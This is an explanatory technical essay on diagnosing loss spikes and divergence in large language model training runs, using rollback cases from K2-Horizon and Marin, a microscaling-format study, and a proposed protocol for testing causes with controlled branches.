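The *K2-Horizon* team faced the same question at a larger scale. Near step 199,555 of the first phase of its 375-billion-parameter run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. When the run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, the loss spiked again at nearly the same place. Of ten resumed attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those six spiked within the next four steps.

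The engineers then rolled back further, to step 196,000. The new run passed the trouble spot without a spike, as did four later resumes from step 199,500. Counting each pass as a trial gives the following result:

| Attempts that reached the trouble spot | Spiked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deeper rollback | 5 | 1 |
| After the deeper rollback | 0 | 5 |

If these were 11 independent trials with the same risk, and five of them spiked, the chance that all five spikes would come before the rollback is 6 in 462, or 1.3%. But the trials were not independent, because the earlier attempts shared one saved state at step 199,500. The run from step 196,000 produced a new state at step 199,500, and the four later resumes presumably started from it. The 1.3% figure is therefore reasonable evidence that the old state was more prone to spikes than the new one, but the episode is closer to a single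 trial of whether deeper rollbacks cure spikes.

*K2-Horizon* doesn't mention skipping any data, so the replay probably used the same batches. If it did, the batches near step 199,538 were harmless to the new state, which agrees with PaLM's result.

A rollback can also succeed only if something in the run changes. If the software had been fully deterministic, with the same data and settings, the run from step 196,000 would have repeated the earlier one and hit the same spike. But tiny rounding differences could have grown over 3,500 steps into noticeably different weights. A rollback with no deliberate change is a little like using another random seed, so its success doesn't identify a cause.

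The trouble returned about 320 steps past the original spot, when the loss spiked near steps 199,860 and 199,900. The loss spiked again near step 200,520, and the run resumed more than 40 times from the checkpoint at step 200,500. It got past that point only after a rollback to step 200,000.

The team lets its monitor resume from the same checkpoint repeatedly, because repeated failures at one step alert an engineer to a bad checkpoint. But with one check every 30 minutes, 40 failures could delay the run by about 20 hours.

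Rolling back further had a more lasting effect on the spike that began at step 84,114 and reached 5.4. The run resumed from step 82,001, more than 2,000 steps before the spike, and the path that led to the final model shows no such spike over the same steps. It isn't clear whether a shorter rollback would have worked.

### What forty steps require

A replay from step 199,500 needs only about 40 steps to reach the trouble spot, or 0.02% of the phase. At about 33.6 million tokens per step, this takes roughly 1.9 × 10^20 operations, about as much compute as a sizable proxy experiment that trains a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 32 billion tokens.

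Memory is the harder limit, because taking fewer steps doesn't reduce the amount needed. The model has 379 billion parameters, including its embeddings. Each parameter needs four bytes for its 32-bit weight, plus eight bytes for AdamW's two averages if they also use 32 bits. This comes to 4.6 terabytes, or the full memory of 57 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, before counting the gradients and the values inside the layers.

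A run restarted from step 196,000 takes about 3,540 steps, or 1.7% of the phase. Five runs with a remedy and five without would use as much compute as 17% of the phase. A developer therefore needs a checkpoint close enough to the failure to keep the repeated runs short, but early enough to give the remedy time to work.

### Marin's 32-billion-parameter run

Marin tried several remedies while training its 32-billion-parameter model in 2025. The model used a Llama-style design without QK-norm, and its loss spiked much more often than that of Marin's 8-billion-parameter model. A trial run with 70 billion parameters had also been stable without QK-norm, so size alone doesn't explain the spikes.

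The team first treated the spikes while training continued:

- At about step 56,400, it lowered the limit on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2, which was roughly the norm's ordinary value.
- At about step 72,200, it began limiting updates that were more than two standard deviations above their recent average size. These large updates had always come before the jumps in the gradient norm.
- It also tried skipping such updates completely.

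These measures made the spikes milder but did not stop them. By step 80,000, the team could no longer avoid severe spikes. It had accidentally turned off the limit on updates for much of the last 6,000 steps, which may have made the instability worse.

The team then started new runs from around that point. In one, it rebuilt the optimiser state using the history of updates from the last good checkpoint. Training was steadier for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. In another, it kept the weights but replaced AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser. The spikes came slightly later, and the loss eventually climbed. The team says it needed more time to tune Muon for this model, so the second failure is weak evidence against the optimiser.

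Finally, it loaded the weights from step 80,000 into a model with the same width and depth but with QK-norm. Adding QK-norm to a trained model changes its attention weights, so the loss rose at first. It recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or 300 steps, and the spikes did not return in the remaining 80,000 steps before the final decay.

The team also warmed the learning rate up again over 1,000 steps, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of QK-norm. A branch with the same warmup but no QK-norm would have shown how much the warmup contributed. Still, a 1,000-step warmup can hardly explain stability that lasted 80,000 steps, especially when the other branches failed within a few thousand.

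Marin concluded that the problem lay in attention, which is probably right because QK-norm acts only there. But the team describes gradient and update norms and gives no measurements of the attention logits, so it is still an inference that large logits led to the spikes in this case.

The Marin team also reports no branch with a lower learning rate. The peak rate was 0.0007, nearly five times that of K2-Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model, although Marin's batch was also larger. The team acknowledges that other large models have trained well without QK-norm and that better tuning might have made it unnecessary. The experiment shows that QK-norm fixed this run, but it doesn't establish that every model of this size needs it.

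Later in the same run, near step 190,000, the training loss shifted to a new level while the losses on held-out text stayed steady. This suggested a problem with the data rather than an unstable model, probably a poor shuffle that had grouped similar documents together. The team restarted from step 160,000 with a different shuffling method and replaced some of the mathematical data, which had contained test questions. The shift did not return. The team had changed two things, but the steady held-out losses and the nature of the shift make the shuffle the more likely cause.

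### Changing the number format partway through

A small experiment can include the clean comparisons that Marin's run lacked. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, by Su, Kwun and colleagues (2025), tested changing the number format at two points in the same run.

Microscaling formats store numbers in blocks, usually of 32, that share one scale. The scale is a power of two, so it can't fit every block exactly. For example, if three normalisation weights in a block are 0.884, 0.897 and 0.904, a scale of 1/512 turns them into about 453, 459 and 463. All three exceed 448, the maximum of the eight-bit E4M3 format, so the software stores each as 448. They all come back as 0.875, and the differences between them are lost.

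The researchers had seen sharp, lasting divergence in language models trained with these formats. To study it, they trained a much smaller network, with four layers and a width of 512, to copy the output of another network. Training was stable in 32 bits but diverged in E4M3 at about step 5,090.

They then returned to step 4,500 or step 5,080, changed the number format and continued with the same weights and batch sequence.

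| Change | From step 4,500 | From step 5,080 |
|---|---|---|
| Use 32 bits everywhere | Prevented divergence | Delayed it |
| Stop using the low-precision format in the backward pass | Prevented it | Delayed it |
| Keep the values passed between layers in 16 bits | Delayed it | Delayed it |
| Keep the normalisation weights out of the low-precision format | Delayed it | Delayed it |
| Increase the shared scale by a factor of two | Did not help | Did not help |

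Switching to 32 bits removed the cause at both restart points. But at the later one, ten steps before the divergence, the optimiser state or the weights were apparently already too damaged for the switch to help. A developer who tested only that point could have wrongly concluded that the number format was not responsible.

Su and colleagues also found that the run tended to diverge once the error in the low-precision gradient was about twice as large as the correct gradient. They estimated this error by comparing two runs. The weights in those runs had drifted apart, so some of the difference may not have come from rounding. Computing both gradients from one checkpoint and one batch would remove this uncertainty without further training.

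The researchers next trained language models from scratch with two of the promising changes. Training was stable in every eight-bit configuration they tried. With E4M3 weights and 16-bit values between layers, models of 160 million to 540 million parameters matched the loss of fully 16-bit models. These results support the diagnosis, but the researchers tested the mid-run changes by continuing a small network at its full size, so those tests don't show that a small network can continue a large run.

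### A protocol for testing a cause

These cases suggest the following procedure.

1. Define the failure before starting any branch. For a recurring spike, this could be a loss above 1.2 within 100 steps of the original onset. Otherwise it is easy to adjust the definition until a favoured remedy appears to work.

2. Keep checkpoints from several distances before the failure, and test the remedy from at least two of them. A remedy that works only from the earlier point may have the right target but need more time.

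3. Run unchanged control branches. If the failure doesn't return in the controls, its absence in a changed branch means nothing. When the controls fail only some of the time, the required number of repeats rises. If 60% of them fail, three clean branches in a row have a 6% chance of occurring by luck, and five have a 1% chance.

4. Change one thing at a time. The chemistry model's developers stopped its irreversible spikes by moving the normalisation layers and lowering β₂, so *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* leaves open which change was necessary. If a change requires a fresh optimiser or a new warmup, the controls should get the same fresh optimiser and warmup.

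5. Repeat the changed and unchanged branches equally often. If every control fails and every changed branch succeeds, the chance of such a clean split is 5% with three of each, 1.4% with four and 0.4% with five. This assumes the branches are independent and the change has no effect. Using several starting checkpoints helps to avoid K2-Horizon's problem, where most attempts shared the same two saved states. The branches should also take turns on the same machines, so that a faulty machine can't favour one group.

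6. Continue past the point where the failure used to occur. K2-Horizon's spikes returned after about 320 steps, and Marin's after a few thousand. In K2-Horizon's first phase, the path that led to the final model had about one spike episode per 2,500 steps. If episodes occurred at random at that rate, a clean stretch would need to last about 7,600 steps before luck became an unlikely explanation, with a chance of 5%.

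7. Check whether the suspected quantity has stopped growing. If the loss stays normal but the attention logits still double every 1,000 steps, the remedy has probably only postponed the failure. A stable value over the same period is better evidence of a cure, and may allow a shorter test.

8. Remove the remedy from a branch that has recovered. If the suspected quantity starts to grow again and the failure returns, the case for the cause is much stronger. The failure may not return if the model has moved out of its fragile state, so a negative result is less informative.

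Comparing saved weights can narrow down the possible causes before any restart. In the chemistry model, the researchers computed the largest eigenvalue for each layer's weights. After a spike, these values suddenly became much more alike across the feed-forward layers, but not across the attention layers. That suggests the damage was in the feed-forward layers. The failure may have begun elsewhere, but those layers are a sensible target for the first branch.

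### Where a smaller continuation could work

The next table gives a judgement for each kind of failure, based on its mechanism. Most of the combinations have not been tested directly.

| Failure | Short branch at full size | Fewer machines or a smaller batch | Fewer layers or parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike that recurs at the same step | Good, if it starts close enough | Fewer machines should work, but a smaller batch changes the trigger | Very unlikely |
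| Growing attention or output logits | Good from a late checkpoint | Promising, and a smaller batch may bring the failure sooner | Unlikely with reused weights |
| Late divergence in eight bits | Good from a late checkpoint | Promising, if the outliers remain | Unlikely for the whole model |
| Loss above its forecast | Useful for testing a recent change | Useful only against a matching control | Poor, because the expected loss changes too |
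| Stall on one slice of the data | Often too short | Promising for testing a conflict in the data | Poor, because the model's capacity changes |
| Drop in a benchmark score | Useful only if the weights are at fault | Promising after the evaluation has passed its checks | Poor |
| Under-trained token | Good for testing whether more examples help | Good, and a smaller batch gives a rare token more weight | Possible with a new small model and the same vocabulary |
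| Faulty machine | Good, but may need many repeats | Good, if the suspect machine stays in the test | Good |
| Bug in parallel code | Good | Good, if the test keeps the suspect way of splitting the model | Good, if the bug doesn't depend on size |

Testing a model with fewer layers or parameters is most useful when the failure doesn't depend on what the model has learned. A faulty multiplication circuit can corrupt random weights as easily as trained ones. The SmolLM3 fault, which gave different parts of a matrix the same random seed, needed only two GPUs and a new model to appear. Continuing from a checkpoint would be the wrong test for a fault in the initial weights, because it skips the initialisation.

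If a failure depends on learned weights, a developer can instead continue training one layer by itself. Suppose the developer suspects rounding in the output layer of the 375-billion-parameter model, a layer with about 1.5 billion parameters. They could record the vectors that enter it for a few billion tokens, then train one copy of the layer with 16-bit arithmetic and another with 32-bit. Each copy would keep the layer's full width, learned weights and optimiser state, and would need only about 18 gigabytes of storage at 12 bytes per parameter.

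The recorded vectors would take far more space. At a width of 6,144 and two bytes per entry, the vectors for 1 billion tokens need about 12 terabytes, so it might be better to compute them during the test. That requires the rest of the model, but not its gradients or optimiser state.

Such a test would also miss any feedback between the output layer and the rest of the model, because the incoming vectors would stay fixed when the output layer changed. If rounding errors still grew in the 16-bit copy and stayed small in the 32-bit one, the test would have isolated the mechanism at the large model's width. If neither copy failed, the developer would still need a full-size branch.
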